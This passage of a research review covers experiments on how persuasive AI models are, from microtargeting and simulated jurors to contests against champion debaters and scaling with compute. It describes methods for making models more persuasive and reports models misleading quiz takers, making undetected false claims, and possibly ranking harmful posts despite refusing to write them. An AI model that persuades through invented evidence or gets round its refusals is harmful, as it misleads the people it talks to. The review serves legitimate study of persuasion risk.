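MIT News' *Study* describes a 2022 study in which Ben Tappin and colleagues measured this benefit. They showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to over 23,000 people, and used the results to train a model to match advertisements to viewers. They then tested several strategies on 5,000 more people. Advertisements matched to viewers by a single trait, such as party affiliation, were up to 70% more effective than the one that worked best overall. Matching on more traits, such as age and moral values, didn't add anything. The benefit differed a lot between the two issues, and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand,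 one of the researchers, said that targeting was often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

Tappin's model chose from finished advertisements, while a language model can write a new message for each listener. Early studies of such tailoring disagreed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found consistent but rather small benefits from matching political advertisements to personality. It measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were, not whether anyone changed their mind.

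In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured attitudes directly. GPT-4 used participants' age, politics and other attributes to tailor messages on four policy issues. The researchers compared these with generic messages, and also showed some participants messages tailored to the wrong attributes.

| Message | Average persuasive effect |
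|---|---|
| Generic | 6.2 pp |
| Tailored to the reader's attributes | 4.8 pp |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.1 pp |

The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones, and on sanctions against China they were clearly less persuasive, at 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic messages. Messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's picture of each group's beliefs may have been inaccurate or stereotyped. Wrongly tailored messages were only half as effective as generic ones, so a persuader with a bad model of the listener may do better with a generic message.

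*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but neither tailoring the messages nor letting people talk with the AI worked demonstrably better than one generic message. The conversation result matters for the algorithm because a conversation gives the persuader several chances to update.

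The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from live debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans recruited online were each randomly assigned to debate either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates lasted about ten minutes and covered questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

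The headline result was that GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. The figure compares people who held the same view beforehand, one of whom debated the personalised GPT-4 and the other an ordinary human opponent. Leaving out ties, the first person would end up agreeing more with their opponent in about 64 of 100 such comparisons. The figure is therefore not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. It comes from the odds of higher agreement, which were 81.2% greater with the personalised GPT-4 (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

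Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also beat GPT-4 without the personal facts, but they have since found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of agreement were 48.7% higher with personalisation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personalisation may have helped a great deal or not at all. The human debaters didn't detectably benefit from the facts either, although they had little time to use them.

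These experiments mostly gave the model only a few demographic labels for each person. A chatbot that has talked with someone for months would also know what he is proud of and which arguments he has already rejected. It could work out some of his traits without asking, too. *The AI interviewer* cites earlier research showing that language models can infer personality from ordinary chats. The disappointing results for targeting by age and party are therefore weak evidence about how persuasive such a chatbot would be, though they do show that more data doesn't automatically make a message more persuasive.

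### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have become good at forecasting how people respond on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

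*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also compared models, testing how well they forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 experts (0.87), while those of the older, less capable GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.07. The argument from prediction would lead us to expect this gap, but the evidence comes from two models and a single study.

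Putting *r* = 0.85 into the best-of-*n* formula would be a mistake, because that correlation covers hundreds of effects from many different experiments, some of which are easy to tell apart. A persuader has to rank messages that all argue for the same thing, and were perhaps all written by the same model. Such similar messages are harder to rank, so the correlation among them could be far lower than 0.85.

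Forecasts are also worse for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Personalisation needs to predict these, such as when a message works on anxious people but backfires on confident ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a project in which GPT-4 replicated 154 psychology experiments. It recovered 76% of the main effects, which are differences that hold on average, but only 47% of the interactions.

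Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in the published version of the 70-experiment study. A manipulator could still use these predictions, because choosing the best message only requires ranking the messages correctly. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model which refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones by how much harm they would do.

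### Practising on simulated listeners

If a model can stand in for a listener, a persuader can practise on it instead of on real people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such listeners from equations that describe how people revise their beliefs. They simulated a courtroom, using evidence from real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecution and chose how to present the evidence, and another played the court.

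Suppose that a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is eight times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Three of the simulated types would respond differently:

- A juror who follows the laws of probability exactly (a *Bayesian*) moves to 67%.
- A cautious juror who goes only halfway from the old belief to the Bayesian answer moves to 43%.
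- A juror who gives too little weight to the initial odds, taking their square root before applying the evidence, moves to 80%.

A model that has only practised persuading Bayesian listeners may be unprepared for other kinds of listener. Cheng and colleagues trained three small language models to act as prosecutors. Practice against a mixture of listeners increased the average change in belief by 2.5–12% compared with practice against Bayesian listeners alone. The models seemed to learn to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

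The gains held up against GPT-5-mini, which played no part in the training, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test the prosecutors on people. A persuader trained against a simulation may learn to exploit its quirks, but the researchers had some evidence that their simulated listeners resemble real ones. They used past verdicts to estimate how the judge in each of 446 court sessions weighed evidence, then gave these estimates to language models. With these estimates, the stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5–9% more often than when told only what sort of person to imitate.

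### Noisy feedback and changing listeners

The update step requires reliable feedback, which persuaders often don't get outside a laboratory. Rand contrasts politics with selling widgets on Facebook, where the company soon finds out who bought one. A campaign rarely learns how a particular person voted, let alone why.

Even with perfect records, small effects are hard to detect. In a close race, a campaign would need about 19,000 people in each group to measure the difference in vote share between two messages with a margin of error of one percentage point. From samples that large, the campaign could learn which message works better on average, but not which works better for a particular person. That person can hear an argument for the first time only once, and nobody can observe how they would have responded to the other message instead.

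Individuals may also be hard to predict in principle. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained only about 20% of the variance in the two easiest outcomes and about 5% in the other four, and predicted barely better than a simple model with four variables.

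Explaining 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and 20% to about 0.45. These figures shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because predicting how someone will respond to a sentence is much easier than predicting whether they will lose their home in six years, when a lot can happen that isn't in the data. But the results count against assuming that detailed data about someone makes their future behaviour predictable. They matter most for slow manipulation that the persuader has to plan months ahead.

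Listeners also change. By the second week, the man with the debts may have heard the chatbot's best argument three times, and a friend may have given him a reply to it. What persuades voters in one election often fails in the next. The persuader's model of the listener therefore goes out of date, and the persuader has to keep collecting new data.

Noticing manipulation may protect people less than one would hope. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups told people that a political advertisement had been matched to their personality. The matched advertisements were still more persuasive than the others. In the Salvi experiment, about three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realised it was an AI. Participants who believed they were facing an AI shifted further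 towards their opponent's view than those who believed they were facing a human. Salvi and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, since people may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

### Messages that no human has tried

All the measurements of *s* come from messages that somebody thought of and considered worth using. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they could analyse only advertisements that campaigns had produced. A far more intelligent persuader might find kinds of message that aren't in any archive. The spread among existing messages can't rule this out, just as a Victorian doctor who found only small differences between the available fever treatments couldn't have ruled out a drug like penicillin.

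The best-of-*n* calculation could be wrong because it assumes that effects follow a bell curve, which makes extreme effects almost impossible. If one message in a thousand instead shifted people by 20 points, an archive of 617 randomly chosen messages would have a 54% chance of containing none of them (0.999⁶¹⁷ = 0.54), so it might give no sign that such messages exist. A search through 10,000 candidates would almost certainly include several.

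But the persuader would also have to recognise which of its messages are exceptionally persuasive. A model trained on human responses to human messages will be least reliable on messages unlike any it has seen, so it could write an exceptional message and then rank it below an ordinary one. It would probably have to try its strangest ideas on real people to find out which ones work, and most of those people would hear one that fails.

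## AI against expert human persuaders

An AI is superhuman in the modest sense if it persuades better than the best available humans at the same task. Early contests gave mixed results, partly because many used weak models or unskilled human opponents. In 2026 researchers reported a much larger contest against champion debaters and professional canvassers, and AI beat them all. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so it is unclear how much the victory depended on understanding people.

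### Earlier contests

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the models and humans were about equally persuasive. The models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But about 76% of the variation among the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average combines some clear wins and losses for the models. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

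One of the seven studies offered money to both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been told to promote, which was sometimes wrong.

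| Answer the persuader promoted | Quiz takers who chose it with Claude | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead was largest when it was misleading people. But unlike the human persuaders, it became less persuasive as the quiz went on, apparently because quiz takers found out that its advice was unreliable.

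In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 4,955 Americans short political messages written by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4's messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average, but the whole advantage came from messages arguing for right-leaning positions. GPT-4 was about 6 points more persuasive than the consultants when arguing against vaccine mandates, and no more persuasive when arguing for them. This may simply be because the consultants were bad at writing for the right.

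*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 Oxford-style debates between Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing which side was the AI. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score, behind five of the humans. It did better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no better on convincingness, evidence or originality.

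### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the persuaders' targets. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A web application randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

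The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to focus on giving information. The human persuaders came from four groups, and the researchers put unusual effort into finding good ones and motivating them to try hard.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
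| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; top prize £1,000; 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; top prize £1,000; 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; top prize £1,000; 21 days' notice; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds at the same task. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by voting for those they expected to argue best, and everyone else had to use the same ones. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how they did relative to AI.

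AI's average effect was about 13 points. Its lead over each group was far larger than chance would explain, and it came out ahead on all ten issues. The canvassers' defeat is perhaps the most surprising, since they had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. But they lost a lot by moving from the doorstep, where they can use their voice, face and badge, to an anonymous typed chat. There they could only read what the other person wrote and choose their words, and those are the parts of social skill on which a language model should be strongest.

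### How little the humans differed

No individual human matched AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

That comparison is slightly unfair to exceptional people. Most persuaders had only 10 or 20 conversations, so the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average and could underestimate a brilliant persuader. When the researchers removed this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as persuasive as AI, so these three are weak evidence that anyone was better.

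The human persuaders also differed very little from one another. The pooled standard deviation within groups was about 0.7 points. If that figure holds for the general public, even a tournament that perfectly selected the top tenth would produce winners only about 1.2 points better than average, because the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The actual winners beat the random members of the public by 2.5 points. More pay, notice and practice probably explain much of the difference.

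These results help to settle the argument about the skill ceiling. Skeptics who doubt that extraordinary persuaders exist seem to be right about humans in these conversations. But AI moved listeners further than humans did, so the small spread among human persuaders doesn't reflect a limit on how far listeners can be moved. In the debaters' experiment, AI's lead over them was more than eight times the standard deviation among individual persuaders.

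The small spread also limits how much intelligence can explain. If intelligence correlates with persuasiveness at 0.27, as it does with leadership, an extra 15 IQ points would add about 0.2 points of attitude change (0.27 × 0.7), and a debater would need an IQ above 500 to match AI. That IQ figure isn't meaningful in itself, but the calculation suggests that AI's advantage comes from something other than having more of whatever makes one human more persuasive than another.

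### Coaching the debaters

In board games, people have improved by studying the AI that beats them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried the same thing with 43 of the debaters, who spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their past conversations to see how far each one had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written at any point.

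The debaters changed how they argued. Their messages grew 19% longer, and they made about 54% more claims that someone could check. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement over their earlier performance was only about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters with AI in their own experiment, not with AI's average across three experiments.)

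Eight hours of coaching isn't long, and the debaters already had an average of nine years' competitive experience, which may have left little room for quick improvement. The coaching also couldn't make anyone type much faster.

### Raising money

The fourth experiment asked people for money, because they can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked for about ten minutes with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

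Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7 pence per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3 points, or about 21 pence per person. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

The canvassers had done this task for a living, so it was a fair test of their skill. But the stakes were tiny, and Linch thinks the study overstates its result because asking for part of a £1 bonus may not resemble asking for a real donation. By comparison, AppcoUK's 22,583 donors had given an average of about £36 each. People may also give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their own bank account.

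Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and helping them plan when and how to act. They also found it more empathetic. Some of this may be a halo effect, since someone who has just been persuaded to give 80p will probably think well of whoever persuaded them.

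### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted all participants. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, most about ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
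| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still 1.5 points ahead, a small but real lead. It is impressive that any effect remained after a single 14-minute chat, and this counts against the idea that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The result also suggests that a would-be manipulator couldn't rely on one conversation to change someone's mind permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect.

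The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. When people received another £1 bonus then, those who had talked with Claude gave about 1.4 points more than those who had talked with a canvasser, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to +5.0.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds. AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference in throughput explained AI's lead:

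1. They set targets for the AI based on how the debaters had written, at 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.
2. They held back each of the AI's messages for a randomly chosen time, averaging 92 seconds.
3. They told the models how many words to write. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day.
4. They compared this *constrained* AI with the coached debaters and with an unconstrained AI arguing about the same issues.

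The daily correction works like a runner adjusting her pace to finish in a set time. If *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already completed, then:

new target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, if a model has averaged 60 words per message over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. By the end, the constrained AI had averaged 55 words, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

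The constrained AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unconstrained AI scored 4.2 points higher than its constrained version. So the same models lost their whole advantage over the best human group when they had to write like people.

The experiment changed length and speed together, and the number of claims fell as a result, so it can't show which of the three mattered. A long delay might make a chat less engaging whatever the messages contain. Short messages may also have handicapped the models unfairly, since developers mostly train them to write long answers.

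### Why claims matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important factor is *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12. People rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

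Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect. This close fit is between group averages, and individual conversations vary far more. The groups also differed in many ways besides the number of claims they made.

The number of checkable claims also explains persuasiveness less well in the comparison that matters most, between AI and coached debaters. Judging from how much coaching increased the number, the debaters seem to have made only four or five such claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the constrained AI, which made 12. A statistical model that adjusts for the number of claims puts humans 1.4 points ahead of AI, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Perhaps the debaters picked stronger claims or were better at answering objections.

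Making more claims could persuade people for several reasons. Each claim might add a little. People might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener. In that case, an AI that can send ten arguments at once wouldn't need to predict which one will work on whom.

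In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time, which helps to separate the effect of facts from the effect of length.

| What the AI did | Words per conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Argued normally, with evidence | 1,226 | 10.9 points |
| Kept its replies as short as possible | 588 | 13.8 points |
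| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | not given | 3.8 points |

Halving the length of the conversations didn't detectably weaken the effect, but removing the facts eliminated most of it. Without facts, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, which did little to make up for the loss. In a second study, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, so the AI didn't depend much on reacting to what people said. But even the short conversations contained about 18 claims, only a third fewer than the normal ones, and there were no human persuaders for comparison. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

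Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in their quiz to its expressing more conviction than the humans. But when Hackenburg and colleagues looked for this, they found that their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

### Whether the claims have to be true

If AI persuades people mainly with facts, there may be little to fear. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models change minds the same way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that this is good news about human reason. Responding to the contest with the debaters, he writes that the way AI works "isn't some sinister magic" (quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, 2026). He thinks persuasion requires evidence,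 so what people can be persuaded of will depend on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

But the claims didn't have to be accurate. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variance in persuasive effects, while the total number of claims explained 89%. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05). So AI seems to persuade people more by drawing on wide knowledge to argue its case than by any hypnotic power, but its audience can't tell when it is wrong. It could therefore manipulate people simply by inventing evidence.

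Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, and the quiz takers who became warier of Claude are an example. But their answers could be marked right or wrong, whereas someone who hears a false statistic about immigration may never find out that it is false.

### Volume or intelligence

On one reading, AI won by writing more, without understanding its listeners any better than the debaters did. When both sides wrote at the same pace, they tied. A debating team with a library of prepared answers might have matched the AI, but the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. If this reading is right, typing speed and ready access to facts were enough to win, so the contest is weak evidence that a more intelligent machine would be better at manipulating people.

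On the other reading, composing relevant arguments that fast is itself a cognitive superiority. We would call a chess program better than a grandmaster if it found in one second the moves the grandmaster needs an hour to find. Speed counts as a mental ability in people too, and von Hippel linked it to charisma. Producing a lot of text is not enough. Costello's AI without facts could write as fluently as the others, but it persuaded hardly anyone. A persuader has to understand a stranger's objection and know a great deal about the subject to write 300 useful words in reply.

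The second reading seems right about what AI did, and the first seems right about what it didn't need to do. Broad knowledge and quick reasoning are central to general intelligence, so the contest supports the claim that intelligence can bring persuasive power. It doesn't show that AI understands people better than a champion debater, which is the kind of skill most people imagine a master manipulator having.

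An advantage from making more claims would also grow differently from an advantage from choosing better ones. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, tripling it again would add another 4, but each message would run to nearly 900 words and take almost four minutes to read. Few people would put up with that for long. An AI that wins by volume is therefore fairly close to its limit, while one that kept improving its choice of claims might not be.

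Speech would be a good test of whether AI's advantage comes from producing words faster. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in the text chats, including time spent reading and thinking, whereas people talk at around 150. A debater could speak 294 words in two minutes, so if speed is what matters, much of AI's advantage should disappear over the phone. Human experts might also benefit from their voices and faces, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening over video added nothing.

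### Paid strangers

The people being persuaded had all signed up for a paid online study and stayed to chat with a stranger. People who would not agree to such a conversation may respond differently, and outside a study anyone can leave a chat within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested, and that AI's lead over strangers may not hold against a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

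Linch accepts that AI beat the experts but calls the set-ups "quite contrived", and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a median human and a median professional. This is lower than the contest implies because Linch's idea of persuasion is much broader and includes skills such as building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and inventing an ideology. Nobody has run a controlled contest between AI and human experts in most of these skills, so Linch relies largely on an impression of how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. The experiments are much better evidence than that impression for short typed arguments between strangers, where AI is already superhuman in the modest sense.

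## Whether more capable models persuade better

Larger models persuade people better, but persuasiveness rises slowly with size, and how developers train and instruct a model can matter more. Researchers have tested this on people by comparing models of very different sizes and by ranking the leading companies' latest models. AI can also beat expert debaters in typed conversation, but that result doesn't show whether a more capable model persuades better than a less capable one, or by how much.

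### Model size and single messages

The first large test suggested that more capable models would soon stop becoming more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. They gave the open models the same further training, so these models differed mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

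A model of average size shifted attitudes by 5.8 points, and each doubling of size added about 0.9 points. The returns diminish because each doubling takes twice as many extra parameters as the one before. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models in the test, were not detectably more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

The weakest models failed in simple ways, such as writing garbled text, wandering off topic or not arguing for the assigned side. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, they could no longer detect a link between model size and persuasiveness. The leading models already wrote coherently and on topic every time, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon. This evidence suggests that a model needs enough ability to make a coherent case, but that further size adds little to its persuasiveness.

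### Ten times the computing power

A conversation gives a capable model more opportunities to persuade than a single message does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model for nine minutes on average and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Reading a message written by GPT-4.5 shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and talking with it shifted them by 3.6 points more.

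The models' training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them on text, varied more than 10,000-fold. The researchers used outside estimates for the companies' own models.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 pp | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Open models that the researchers trained identically for conversation | 1.8 pp | 1.4 to 2.3 |
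| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.3 pp | −1.2 to 1.9 |

The second row gives the cleanest comparison because its models had the same post-training. The interval in the third row is too wide to show whether larger size made the companies' own models more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuasive effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. If the overall trend continued, ten times the compute would raise this to 12.2 points and a hundred times to 13.8. Doubling the effect would take about 4.6 million times the compute. The trend can't be relied on that far, but the figure shows how slowly persuasiveness rises with compute.

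Factors other than scale could also make a large difference to persuasiveness. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

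This is evidence against size as the main cause, but less clear evidence against general capability. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training for its own reasons, and the newer version may have been better at many tasks besides persuasion. Compute measures how much arithmetic was used to train a model, and two models with the same compute can differ a lot in what they can do.

### Training and instructing a model to persuade

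Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful training method was a form of the best-of-*n* search described earlier. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, teaching it to read part of a conversation and predict how persuasive the conversation would be. This predictor then chose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a new conversation. The next table compares this method with the other changes they tested.

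| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Picking the best reply, open models | 2.3 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Picking the best reply, companies' own models | 0.6 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp | 8.5 pp |

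Using the predictor to pick replies helped the companies' models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. The same method raised a Llama model of only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The predictor was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was more capable than the small model alone, and the result isn't a clear case of a narrow, weak model becoming a strong persuader.

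Training models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three rounds and randomly assigned 835 people to read messages written by the model after one of these rounds, messages by GPT-4, or neutral text. Training the model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further round that taught it to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones added nothing detectable. However, the model had already been trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write an ordinary argument. GPT-4 also did no better than neutral text, which is odd because many other experiments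 have found it persuasive.

Of the eight prompts in the 2025 study, the one asking the model to give facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than just asking it to be persuasive. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less effective than just asking it to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt and training. These conversations shifted attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

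### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An AI model fact-checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer version got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong.

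The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that needs twenty facts for one side of an argument may run out of good ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive. A developer who rewarded only persuasion could therefore unintentionally get a misleading model.

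Among the models with identical conversational training, larger ones persuaded better and made a higher share of accurate claims.

### Rankings of the leading models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models argued either for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition or against a $15 minimum wage. In November, three newer models and Grok 4 argued against the participant's view on one of these issues.

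The table shows how much each persuader increased the share of people who took its side, compared with a control group.

| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Human campaign video | 13.5 pp | 5.9 pp |
| **November 2025** | | |
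| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 pp | 16.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 pp | 14.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 pp | 10.7 pp |

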